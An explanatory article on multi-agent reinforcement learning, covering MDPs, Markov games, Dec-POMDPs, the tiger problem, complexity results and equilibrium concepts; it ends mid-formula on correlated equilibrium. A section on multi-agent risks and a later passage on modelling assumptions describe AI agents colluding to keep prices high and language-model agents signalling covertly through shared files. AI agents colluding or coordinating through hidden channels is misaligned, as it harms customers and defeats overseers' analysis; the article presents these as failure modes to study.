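# Multi-agent reinforcement learning: frameworks for cooperation and competition, and how they fail

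## What changes when several agents learn at once

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several decision-makers, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent observes something about the environment, picks an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Warehouse robots sharing aisles, a pair of chess programs, and software traders in one market can all learn this way. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a single agent. In MARL, each agent's results depend on what the others do, and their behaviour changes as they learn.

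Engineers can sometimes choose between one central controller and several separate agents. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of three robots that gather items on a grid, each with six possible actions. A central controller would have to choose among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations at every step, while three separate agents would each choose among only six actions but would have to coordinate. Central control isn't an option for cars in city traffic or search robots out of contact with any base, which have to decide for themselves on the spot.

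### One agent on its own

The standard model of a single learner is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a starting state (or a probability for each possible one), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what comes next, so the earlier history adds nothing. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The agent's aim is a policy with the highest expected discounted return, the sum

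r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

where r₀ is the first reward, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An equivalent reading is that the process stops after each step with probability 1 − γ.

Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover that has to return to its base. It can take a steep slope straight there. Half the time it arrives, for a reward of 10; otherwise it falls and is destroyed, for a reward of −10. It can also take a longer route past two sites. The first leg succeeds with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.8, each for a reward of −1. Failure on either leg leaves the rover permanently stuck, for a reward of −3. The last leg always succeeds and earns 10.

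The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy, and for the rover we can work it out backwards. With γ = 0.95, the second site has a value of 10. The first has a value of 0.8 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) + 0.2 × (−3) = 6.2. The start, by the long route, has a value of 0.9 × (−1 + 0.95 × 6.2) + 0.1 × (−3), or about 4.1. The slope has a value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, so the rover should take the long route. With γ = 0.5, the value of the long route drops to −0.03 and the slope becomes the better choice. The discount factor is therefore part of the problem statement, because changing it can change the best policy.

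That calculation relied on the transition probabilities, which a learner normally does not know. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, does without them. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Each time it takes a in s, receives reward r and lands in a new state s′, it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

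where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The bracket holds the gap between the old estimate and a fresh one built from what just happened. Suppose the rover values the move out of the first site at 0, makes the move, and reaches the second site, whose best action it already values at 10. The fresh estimate is −1 + 0.95 × 10 = 8.5, and with α = 0.1 the old one rises from 0 to 0.85. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge to the true values. Picking the highest-valued action in each state is then optimal.

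Policy gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The policy π has parameters φ, typically the weights of a neural network, and the algorithm moves them in the direction

∇J(φ) ∝ E{ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s; φ) }

Here J is the policy's expected return, Q is the return that follows an action under the current policy, and E averages over the states and actions that policy produces. The term ∇ log π points towards parameters that make action a more likely in state s. Multiplying by Q makes the update larger for actions with high returns. Q-learning ends with one action per state, whereas a policy gradient method can represent any mixture of actions. This difference can decide a game against an opponent, but it matters little to a lone agent in an MDP, where some deterministic policy is always optimal.

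Both methods assume that the rules of the environment do not change. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states that an agent among other agents faces an MDP as long as the others keep their policies fixed, but not when they learn. MARL researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

### Three small games

Game theory has terms for describing how agents affect each other's rewards. In the simplest kind of game, all agents choose one action at the same time, and their rewards depend on the combination of actions. A small table can fully describe such a game between two agents. Agent 1 chooses the row, agent 2 chooses the column, and each cell lists agent 1's reward followed by agent 2's.

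In a coordination game the two share one payoff. They might be drivers choosing a side of the road:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

In matching pennies each agent shows one side of a coin. Agent 1 wins if the sides match and agent 2 wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

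And in the prisoner's dilemma each agent can cooperate with the other or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a policy that earns an agent the most, given fixed policies of the others. A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy (one policy for every agent, taken together) in which each agent's policy is a best response to the rest. Write Uᵢ for agent i's expected return, πᵢ for its policy and π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone else. The joint policy is an equilibrium if

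Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many agents and actions has at least one, provided the agents may randomise. Checking a candidate takes one single-agent problem per agent: hold the others fixed and see whether this one could do better.

The prisoner's dilemma has a single equilibrium, in which both agents defect. Defecting gives an agent 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, so it is the best response either way. Both agents end up with 1, though each would have received 3 if both had cooperated.

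Matching pennies has no equilibrium in which each agent always plays the same action, because the loser would rather switch. In the only equilibrium, both agents pick heads at random half the time, and each has an average payoff of 0. If either agent departs from even odds, the other can exploit it. For example, if agent 1 shows heads 60% of the time, agent 2's best response is to show tails every time, which wins 0.2 per round on average.

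The coordination game has the opposite problem, too many equilibria. Both drivers keeping left is one, and both keeping right is another. In a third, each driver tosses a fair coin. Neither gains by changing, because left and right give the same expected reward against a partner who chooses at random, but that reward is only 5. The definition of equilibrium doesn't rule out this third case, and two drivers who have never met can't use it to decide which side to take.

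The tables represent three settings. In a cooperative setting, every agent receives the same reward. In a competitive one, the rewards sum to zero, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. Settings in between are mixed-motive, meaning the agents' interests only partly overlap. The setting depends on the reward function, which the designer often chooses. If all three gathering robots score whenever any of them collects an item, the task is cooperative. If only the robots that collected the item score, the task is mixed-motive, because the robots compete for light items but need each other to collect heavy ones.

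### Where the field came from

The payoff table of a one-shot game has no states. Shapley (1953) added them in *Stochastic Games*, where each state has its own game and the agents' joint choice determines both the rewards and the probability of moving to each next state. Solan and Vieille (2015) write in *Stochastic games* that this was the first general dynamic model of a game, and that Shapley proved it has an equilibrium in policies that do not change over time.

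Reinforcement learning researchers adopted stochastic games late. In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) argued that MDP theory leaves no room for a second agent that adapts, and proposed replacing MDPs with stochastic games, which he called Markov games. The paper covered only two agents with opposed rewards and tested them on a simplified soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. A player who steps into an occupied square loses the ball, so a defender who can predict the attacker's moves can block them indefinitely.

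Littman trained two players by ordinary Q-learning and two by minimax-Q, a variant that chooses action probabilities for the best worst-case result. After a million training steps, all four won over 99% of their games against an opponent that moved at random, but this test did not reveal how easily the Q-learners could be beaten. Littman then froze the four policies and trained a new challenger against each. The minimax-Q players won 35% and 37.5% of their games against the challengers, short of the break-even result that a fully trained player should achieve. The Q-learners won none of their games, about 5,500 for one and 1,200 for the other. They failed for the same reason as in matching pennies. Q-learning settles on definite actions, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

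Freezing the policies after training drew criticism because an agent that kept learning could change its habits once an opponent had caught on, and might not need to randomise at all. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman concedes that separating training from testing is awkward but still considers it reasonable to want a finished policy that is hard to exploit. The retrospective also corrects Littman's earlier view of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs. The convergence result for stochastic games dates from 1953 and MDPs from 1957, so the single-agent model is really the special case. Littman doubts whether the mixed-motive setting "can be meaningfully solved".

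In an early study of cooperative learners, *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) distinguished two kinds of Q-learner. An independent learner ignores the other agents and learns values only for its own actions. A joint-action learner learns values for combinations of actions and estimates how the other agents behave. Claus and Boutilier asked how the structure of the game, the way agents explore, and how much they see of each other's actions affect whether they reach a good or a poor equilibrium.

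In the two-driver example, if agent 2 keeps left 70% of the time, an independent learner will come to value left at 7 and right at 3. If agent 2 then drifts to 30%, both values are wrong until the learner has enough new experience. A joint-action learner stores four values (10, 0, 0 and 10) that stay correct whatever agent 2 does, so it only has to revise its estimate of agent 2's habits. But it must be able to see agent 2's actions, and its table grows quickly. For the three gathering robots, it would need 216 entries per state instead of six.

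### Three ways for a group to fail

Single-agent safety research studies whether one system does what its designer wants, but a group can fail even when each member does its own job well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts such failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

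Miscoordination occurs in the cooperative setting, when agents fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal. For example, two drivers miscoordinate if they pick different sides of the road. Because the agents share a goal, there is a clear optimum, and the size of the failure is the shortfall from it. The agents' goals must be identical, so two agents who each want the only available prize don't share a goal, because each wants a different winner.

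In a small experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that is now several generations old, on different driving rules. One copy learned American rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. A second model described road scenes to both. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specially trained pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). The researchers chose conflicting rules on purpose, so the result doesn't estimate how often such failures happen on real roads. It shows that training each agent to follow its own rules can make the pair much worse at coordinating.

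Conflict arises in mixed-motive settings. Hammond and colleagues use the word broadly, to mean any outcome the agents could have improved for some of them without making it worse for the others. War and overfishing are both examples. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma also counts, because each agent gets 1 when both could have got 3 by cooperating.

Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. The usual example is sellers who keep prices high together and profit at their customers' expense. Hammond and colleagues place collusion in competitive settings, meaning those where the designer or the public wants the agents to compete. The payoffs need not sum to zero. Two sellers can gain by colluding, unlike two players of matching pennies, and their payoffs can look just like the prisoner's dilemma, with "cooperate" standing for a high price and "defect" for undercutting.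 Mutual cooperation, which pays each seller 3, is then the failure, and mutual defection is the competition that customers rely on. The payoff table alone is therefore not enough to determine whether cooperation is desirable. Agents with identical goals can also collude, if their designers would reject the goal they share.

Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that apply across the three failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that appear only in the group), and multi-agent security. Most can contribute to more than one failure. For instance, private information can cause teammates to miscoordinate and can push rivals into conflict.

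Of the three failures, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because they come from incentives that more capable agents can pursue more effectively.

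## The formal models: Markov games, Dec-POMDPs and POSGs

Markov games add states to the payoff table, and every agent sees the full state. In a card game or a robot team, each agent usually sees only part of it. Researchers model such settings as partially observable stochastic games (POSGs) or, when the agents share a reward, as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs).

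### Markov games

A Markov game is a tuple, meaning an ordered list of components:

(N, S, {Aᵢ}, T, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀)

- N is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is the set of states.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i. One action from every agent makes up a joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ).
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
- Rᵢ(s, a) is the reward that agent i receives.
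- γ is the discount factor, and b₀ gives the probability of each starting state.

Suppose two gathering robots stand on either side of an empty cell. Both see the whole grid, so both know the state s. Each picks an action from its own policy πᵢ(aᵢ | s) without knowing the other's choice, and both choose to move into the empty cell. The transition function T might give each robot a 50% chance of getting there first. The environment draws the new state s′ from these outcomes and gives the robots rewards R₁(s, a) and R₂(s, a). The next step begins from s′.

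A Markov game with one agent is an MDP. If all agents have the same reward function, it is a multi-agent MDP (MMDP), which a central controller could solve as an ordinary MDP by choosing joint actions. Garrido-Merchán warns that although this equivalence preserves the best achievable reward, separate agents still have the two drivers' problem of settling on one of several equally good joint actions.

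### Adding partial observation

A POSG has two more components:

(N, S, {Aᵢ}, {Oᵢ}, T, Z, {Rᵢ}, γ, b₀)

Oᵢ is the set of observations agent i can receive. Z(o | s′, a) is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation o = (o₁, …, oₙ) after joint action a leads to state s′.

Now give the robots cameras that cover only the neighbouring cells. The environment still moves from s to s′ and pays the rewards, but it no longer shows anyone s′. It draws a joint observation from Z and hands each robot its own part, so robot 1 may see a wall while robot 2 sees an item. A single observation rarely identifies the state, so a robot may need to remember everything it has seen and done. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) therefore depends on its history

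hᵢ = (oᵢ⁰, aᵢ⁰, oᵢ¹, aᵢ¹, …, oᵢᵗ)

where the superscripts count time steps. Rewards are not part of this history. If an agent can see its reward while acting, and the reward carries information about the state, the modeller has to include it among the observations.

A Dec-POMDP is a POSG in which all agents share one reward function R, so the whole team receives the same reward, R(s, a), at each time step. Planning papers usually drop the discount factor and add up the rewards over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Because the agents share a reward, some joint policy is best for all of them. Such a policy generally doesn't exist when agents have separate rewards, so analysts look for equilibria instead.

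| | Every agent sees the state | Agents see only their own observations |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | MDP | POMDP |
| **Shared reward** | MMDP | Dec-POMDP |
| **Any rewards** | Markov game | POSG |

Each model in the table includes everything above it and to its left as a special case. For instance, a Markov game is a POSG in which every agent observes the state itself. Markov games and Dec-POMDPs overlap only in the MMDP. The Dec-MDP is an intermediate case between the MMDP and the Dec-POMDP, in which the agents could determine the state by pooling their observations. An example is a team of robots that each know only their own position, if the state consists only of those positions.

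Game theorists often use the extensive-form game instead, a tree in which each node is one player's turn or a chance event, each branch is a move, and each endpoint has a payoff for every player. Nodes that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player has to act the same way at all of them. A finite-horizon POSG can be turned into a tree by putting the agents' simultaneous moves in sequence and hiding the earlier ones from the agents who move later. Each history of an agent then becomes one of its information sets. Garrido-Merchán notes that histories and information sets group the possible courses of play identically, provided that players never forget what they have seen and done. The tree suits games such as poker. A POSG is more compact when the same states keep recurring, because the tree needs a new node for every route to a state.

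### The two-agent tiger problem

In 2003 Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, adapted a standard single-agent puzzle into what became a common test problem for Dec-POMDPs. Two agents stand in a corridor with two doors. Behind one is a tiger and behind the other is treasure, with equal probability. At each step, each agent can listen, open the left door or open the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. They cannot tell each other what they heard. The team's reward depends on both actions:

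| Joint action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | −2 |
| Both open left | −50 | 20 |
| Both open right | 20 | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −100 |
| One listens, one opens left | −101 | 9 |
| One listens, one opens right | 9 | −101 |

When any agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the next sounds carry no information about where it is. An agent that was listening cannot tell that a door was opened.

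With one step left and no information, the best joint action is to listen, which gives a reward of −2. With two steps, the agents could listen once and then each open the door that seems safe. Both would be right with probability 0.85² = 0.7225, both wrong with probability 0.0225, and split with probability 0.255. The expected reward for that second step is 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100, or about −12.2. Listening again gives −2, so the best total at horizon 2 is −4. Each agent hears correctly 85% of the time, but opening a door is too risky when the other agent may have heard something different.

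At horizon 3 it becomes worthwhile to open a door. Both agents listen twice. An agent that has heard the tiger on the same side both times opens the opposite door, and an agent with conflicting evidence listens again. The last step then has these possible outcomes:

| Outcome at the third step | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 52.2% | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, one listens | 36.8% | 9 |
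| Both listen | 6.5% | −2 |
| They open different doors | 3.3% | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, one listens | 1.1% | −101 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.05% | −50 |

The average is 9.19, and subtracting 4 for the two rounds of listening leaves 5.19. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) gives the same value as the optimum for horizon 3, and 4.80 for horizon 4. A longer horizon can lower the total because the agents have to act at every step and even listening has a negative reward. If they listened during the extra step but ignored what they heard, they would get 5.19 − 2 = 3.19, so the additional evidence raises the total by about 1.6.

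A central controller that received both agents' observations would do much better, even though the observations would be no more accurate. After two rounds of listening it would have four sounds, and it could send both agents to the door that most of the sounds indicated, or have them listen again after a tie. Its average total would be 13.0. The agents average 7.8 less because they can't share observations.

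The penalty for splitting up can even make private information useless. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers who must each enter one of two doors, guided by a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both find the victim and −10 if both choose the wrong door. If the penalty for splitting up is 2, they should follow their signals, which gives an average score of 5.36. If the penalty is 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best plan is to ignore them and both always enter the same door, which averages 0. Trained agents that ignore their observations have therefore not necessarily failed to learn.

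### Counting policies

A brute-force search for the best joint policy in the tiger problem would have to try every pair of individual policies. A deterministic policy assigns one of three actions to each sequence of sounds an agent might have heard. At horizon 3 there are 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 such sequences, counting the empty one at the start, so there are 3⁷ policies per agent and 3¹⁴ joint policies.

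| Horizon | Policies per agent | Joint policies | Best total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | −2 |
| 2 | 3³ = 27 | 729 | −4 |
| 3 | 3⁷ = 2,187 | about 4.8 million | 5.19 |
| 4 | 3¹⁵, about 14 million | about 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4.80 |

The number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, because the number of observation sequences is in the exponent and roughly doubles with each step. At horizon 6 there are already more than 10⁶⁰ joint policies.

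Better algorithms avoid most of this search. According to *Mixed Integer Linear Programming for Exact Finite-Horizon Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (2007), a new exact method based on integer programming solved horizon 4 in 72 seconds, while the only earlier exact method that could solve it took a few hours.

Nair and colleagues improved one agent's policy at a time, which gave up the guarantee of an optimum. With agent 2's policy fixed, agent 1 faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state consists of the tiger's position and whatever agent 2 has heard. The algorithm solves that POMDP, then fixes agent 1's policy and improves agent 2's, and repeats until neither changes. The faster version handled horizon 7 in 30 seconds. But the method can stop at a suboptimal pair of policies, as it sometimes did in a variant with no penalty for opening the right-hand door together when the tiger is there.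 In that variant, opening the right-hand door together twice earns 20 on average. Listening twice earns −4, but neither agent can improve on it alone, because an agent that opens a door by itself risks −101.

### How hard the general problem is

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, that no algorithm can avoid such growth in every case. They considered whether, given the full tables of a Dec-POMDP, a horizon and a number K, there is a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K. For two or more agents and a horizon smaller than the number of states, this question is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means the question is as hard as any in the class.

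The same question takes polynomial time for an MDP and is PSPACE-complete for a POMDP, which makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Polynomial-time algorithms for POMDPs are unlikely, though nobody has ruled them out. For Dec-POMDPs they are impossible, because P and NEXP are provably different, and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. Without a limit on the horizon, the problem is undecidable even for a POMDP, which has only one agent.

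The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of certain types can fill an n × n grid, given rules about which types may sit next to each other. In the Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two grid positions at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its position. The team receives a reward of 0 if the two answers could belong to one valid tiling and −1 if not. Neither agent knows which position the other was shown, so they can guarantee 0 only if both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole grid. With n = 1,024, the game lasts about 40 steps, but each policy has to cover more than a million positions. If the agents could share their positions, they would only need to choose two tiles that fit together.

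The problem is just as hard when the agents' pooled observations reveal the full state, which makes it a Dec-MDP, so hidden information about the world is not the source of the difficulty. Bernstein and colleagues showed this by adding a third agent that sees the entire state but has only one action, so it can neither affect the outcome nor communicate what it sees. Their 2000 paper left the complexity of the two-agent Dec-MDP open, and the 2002 journal version proved it NEXP-complete too.

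Every Dec-POMDP is a POSG, so finding the best joint policy for a team is also NEXP-hard in POSGs. Finding an equilibrium among agents with different rewards is a separate problem with its own hardness results.

Finding a policy guaranteed to be within a fixed distance of the optimum is also NEXP-hard in the worst case, but particular problems can be much easier. In "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\*", Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) restricted agents to remembering their most recent observations and searched only the most promising partial policies. To judge how far the resulting policies fell short of the optimum, they calculated an upper bound on it by assuming that the agents learn the true state every few steps. In a benchmark where two robots push boxes, the policies came within 1% of this bound for horizons of up to 100.

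Other problems are easier because of their structure. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified classes ranging in difficulty from NEXP down to P, including problems where agents do not affect each other's part of the state. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*, studied POSGs in which each agent influences and observes only its own part of the state, old information quickly loses its relevance, and the agents' incentives are aligned closely enough to act like a single shared objective. Under these conditions, agents that learn separately, without communicating, can reach an approximate equilibrium. The resources required grow only slightly faster than a polynomial, without the steep growth in the number of agents seen in earlier methods that relied on sharing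 information.

### Turning a team into one decision-maker

A single agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, the probability of each state given what it has observed. One agent listening for the tiger would be 85% sure it is on the left after hearing it there once, and 97% sure after hearing it there twice. Nothing else in the agent's history helps it predict what comes next, so it can treat the belief as a state, which turns the POMDP into an MDP over beliefs.

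With two agents, a belief about the tiger's location is no longer enough to choose an action. An agent that has heard the tiger on the left twice also needs to predict what its partner will do, which depends on what the partner heard. There is a 4% chance that the partner heard the tiger on the right both times and is about to open the other door. The partner's plan also depends on its beliefs about the first agent, and so on without end.

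One solution is to take the position of a planner who writes both policies in advance. The planner doesn't know what the agents will hear, but can calculate the probability of every combination of state and histories. This distribution is the occupancy state. After both agents have listened once, it has eight entries:

| | Both heard left | Only agent 1 heard left | Only agent 2 heard left | Both heard right |
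|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tiger on the left** | 0.361 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.011 |
| **Tiger on the right** | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.361 |

At each step the planner chooses a decision rule for each agent, which assigns an action to every history the agent might have. The current occupancy state and the chosen rules determine the next occupancy state, because the probabilities already account for all the randomness. The planner therefore faces a deterministic MDP. Garrido-Merchán presents a 2016 theorem by Dibangoye and colleagues that this MDP has the same optimal value as the original Dec-POMDP and that solving it gives an optimal joint policy. The value function also has the same shape as in a POMDP, so planners can adapt single-agent methods.

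Planning is still hard because the number of choices grows rapidly with each step. In the tiger problem, the planner chooses from 9 pairs of rules at the first step, 81 at the second, 6,561 at the third and about 43 million at the fourth.

The other reduction introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees only the information that all the agents have in common. Because the right action for each agent also depends on what it has seen privately, the coordinator gives each agent a prescription, a function that the agent applies to its private information to get an action. An example is "open the right door if the last sound came from the left, otherwise listen". Nayyar and colleagues proved in 2013 that the coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP and can achieve the same rewards as the separate agents can. No actual coordinator is needed, because every agent has the common information and can work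 out the prescriptions for itself.

If the tiger agents could report each sound one step late, only the latest sound would be private, and each agent would have 3² = 9 possible prescriptions at every step, however long the game. If the agents never share anything, the common information is empty and the coordinator becomes the planner from the first reduction. Private information quickly makes the method impractical. Garrido-Merchán calculates that three agents, each with eight possible private observations and four actions, have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations of prescriptions at a single step.

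Both reductions are more useful for planning than for learning. Updating an occupancy state or the coordinator's belief requires every agent's decision rules so far, as well as the transition and observation probabilities, which a learner usually doesn't have. A team can agree on these rules in advance, but an opponent won't reveal its own. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* (2024) applies occupancy states to games between two opponents, and notes that in general neither player has access to the occupancy state during play. A learner can try to estimate the missing quantities, but then loses the guarantee of an exact solution.

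### What the models assume

All these models assume a fixed set of agents, so they do not fit a road that cars keep joining and leaving unless the modeller lists every car that might appear. They also take the reward function R as given. If R leaves out something the designer cares about, the optimal policy is optimal for the wrong goal, and analysing the model will not reveal the mistake.

The tuples also don't describe how agents learn. A policy may respond to what happens during a run, but the model has no rule for how training changes that policy between runs. A modeller could add the other agents' learning algorithms and current parameters to the hidden state, but the state space would then be enormous, and the modeller would have to know how the others learn.

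The choice of action and observation sets is also an assumption, because it determines how agents can communicate. If agents share every observation immediately and without penalty, a Dec-POMDP becomes a POMDP. If sending messages carries a penalty, communication may not make planning any easier, since in some cases the penalty will be too large for messages to be worth sending. Goldman and Zilberstein found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class they studied.

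Leaving out a channel that exists is more serious. A policy can only respond to observations that the model includes, so a missing channel removes joint policies from consideration. A bound such as "no joint policy can earn more than 5.19" then applies only to the policies that remain. If the tiger agents could tap on the wall to pass on what they heard, they could reach 13.0. For a cooperative team, this error only makes the forecast too pessimistic, but it is dangerous when the conclusion is that agents *cannot* coordinate. In a model where two sellers never observe each other's prices or sales, neither can detect and punish undercutting, so an analyst might conclude that they won't sustain high prices. That conclusion no longer follows if the sellers can in fact read each other's prices on a public website.

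Such a channel doesn't have to involve messages. In the tiger problem, an agent can't hear its partner open a door, but in a real corridor it probably could, and the sound would tell the agent that the tiger had moved. Robots can also signal to each other through their positions, and language-model agents can do so by editing files that other agents read. Before relying on a result about what agents cannot do together, a modeller therefore has to check everything that one agent can change and another can observe.

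## What counts as a solution, and what can be computed

When agents have different rewards, "maximise reward" is not a complete goal. An agent can't choose a best policy without assuming something about the others' policies, and the joint policy that is best for one agent may be bad for another. Albrecht and colleagues therefore define a MARL problem as a game model plus a solution concept, which is a condition that a joint policy must meet to count as a solution.

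### The minimax value

In a zero-sum game between two agents, each can plan for the worst case. Agent 1 looks for the policy that earns the most against the most damaging opponent:

max over π₁ of ( min over π₂ of U₁(π₁, π₂) )

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that, in a one-shot game with randomised policies, swapping the order of "max" and "min" gives the same number, called the value of the game. So neither agent loses anything by announcing its action probabilities in advance. Matching pennies has a value of 0. Exploitability is the amount that a best-responding opponent gains beyond the value.

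Shapley extended the idea to Markov games. If V(s′) estimates what agent 1 will earn from each possible next state, the agents face a one-shot game in the current state s. Its payoffs combine the immediate reward with the discounted value of what follows. Shapley's operator replaces the estimate for s with the value of that one-shot game:

V(s) ← val { R₁(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′) }

The sum runs over next states s′, and "val" is the minimax value of the table with one entry for each joint action a. With one agent, "val" becomes a maximum.

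Consider a version of matching pennies in which agent 2 pays agent 1 one point for a match and nothing for a mismatch. After a match on heads they play again; otherwise the game ends. With γ = 0.9, agent 1's payoffs are:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 + 0.9V | 0 |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 |

The value of this table is (1 + 0.9V) / (2 + 0.9V). Starting from V = 0, repeated updates give 0.5, 0.592, 0.605 and then 0.607, where the estimate settles. Both agents then show heads 39% of the time. A match on heads is worth more to agent 1, so agent 2 shows heads less often, and agent 1 has to do the same.

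The updates converge because the operator is a contraction, meaning that applying it to two different estimates multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. The operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, and the updates converge to it from any starting estimate. With γ = 0.9, 50 updates remove more than 99% of the initial error. Littman's minimax-Q makes the same kind of update from experience, without knowing the transition probabilities.

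The value in this example is an irrational number, so an algorithm that works with fractions can only approximate it. Turn-based games are simpler, because neither agent needs to randomise. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gives an exact algorithm for turn-based games in which the agents care about their average reward per step. The algorithm takes polynomial time if the number of positions where chance picks the next move is fixed, though the exponent in the bound roughly doubles with each such position. Lu and colleagues also cite an OpenAI algorithm that finds the positions from which the first player can at least break even. It takes quasi-polynomial time (roughly n^(log n) steps for an input of size n), even when the number of chance positions is not fixed.

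### Nash equilibrium with states

In a Markov Nash equilibrium, each agent's policy depends only on the current state and is a best response to the other policies. If the policies also stay the same at every time step, the equilibrium is stationary. Every discounted Markov game with finitely many agents, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium. An agent can't do better by using its memory, because it faces an ordinary MDP when the other agents' Markov policies are fixed.

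A perfect equilibrium meets the condition from every state. A weaker version meets it only on average over the starting states, so the agents may behave badly in states they don't normally reach. If a sensor fault puts them in such a state, the equilibrium doesn't guarantee anything about what happens next.

Trained agents usually reach an equilibrium only approximately. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its policy, but even a small ε does not mean that the returns are close to those of an exact equilibrium. Albrecht and colleagues give this example:

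| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100, 100 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

The only Nash equilibrium is (A, C), where both agents earn 100. But (B, D), where both earn 1, is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1, since agent 1 would lose by switching and agent 2 would gain only 1. This would still be true if the 100s were raised to a million.

### Chicken and the mediator

Agents in a Nash equilibrium randomise independently. They can sometimes do better with a shared signal, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or stay on course:

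| | Swerve | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Stay** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver stays and the other swerves. In the third, each stays with probability 1/3, so they crash one time in nine. Against this strategy, staying earns 2/3 × 7 = 4.67 on average and swerving earns 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4.67, so neither driver gains by changing.

Now suppose a mediator picks one of the three outcomes without a crash, each with probability 1/3, and privately tells each driver what to do. The average payoff is (6 + 7 + 2) / 3 = 5 each, and neither driver gains by disobeying:

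- A driver who hears "stay" can infer that the other heard "swerve". Obeying earns 7, and swerving would earn 6.
- A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard either instruction. Obeying earns (6 + 2) / 2 = 4 on average, and staying would earn 7 / 2 = 3.5.

This is a correlated equilibrium. Let π(a) be the probability that the mediator recommends joint action a. The condition is that for every agent i, and every rule φ for replacing recommended actions with others,

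Σ π(a) Rᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) ≤ Σ π(a) Rᵢ(a)

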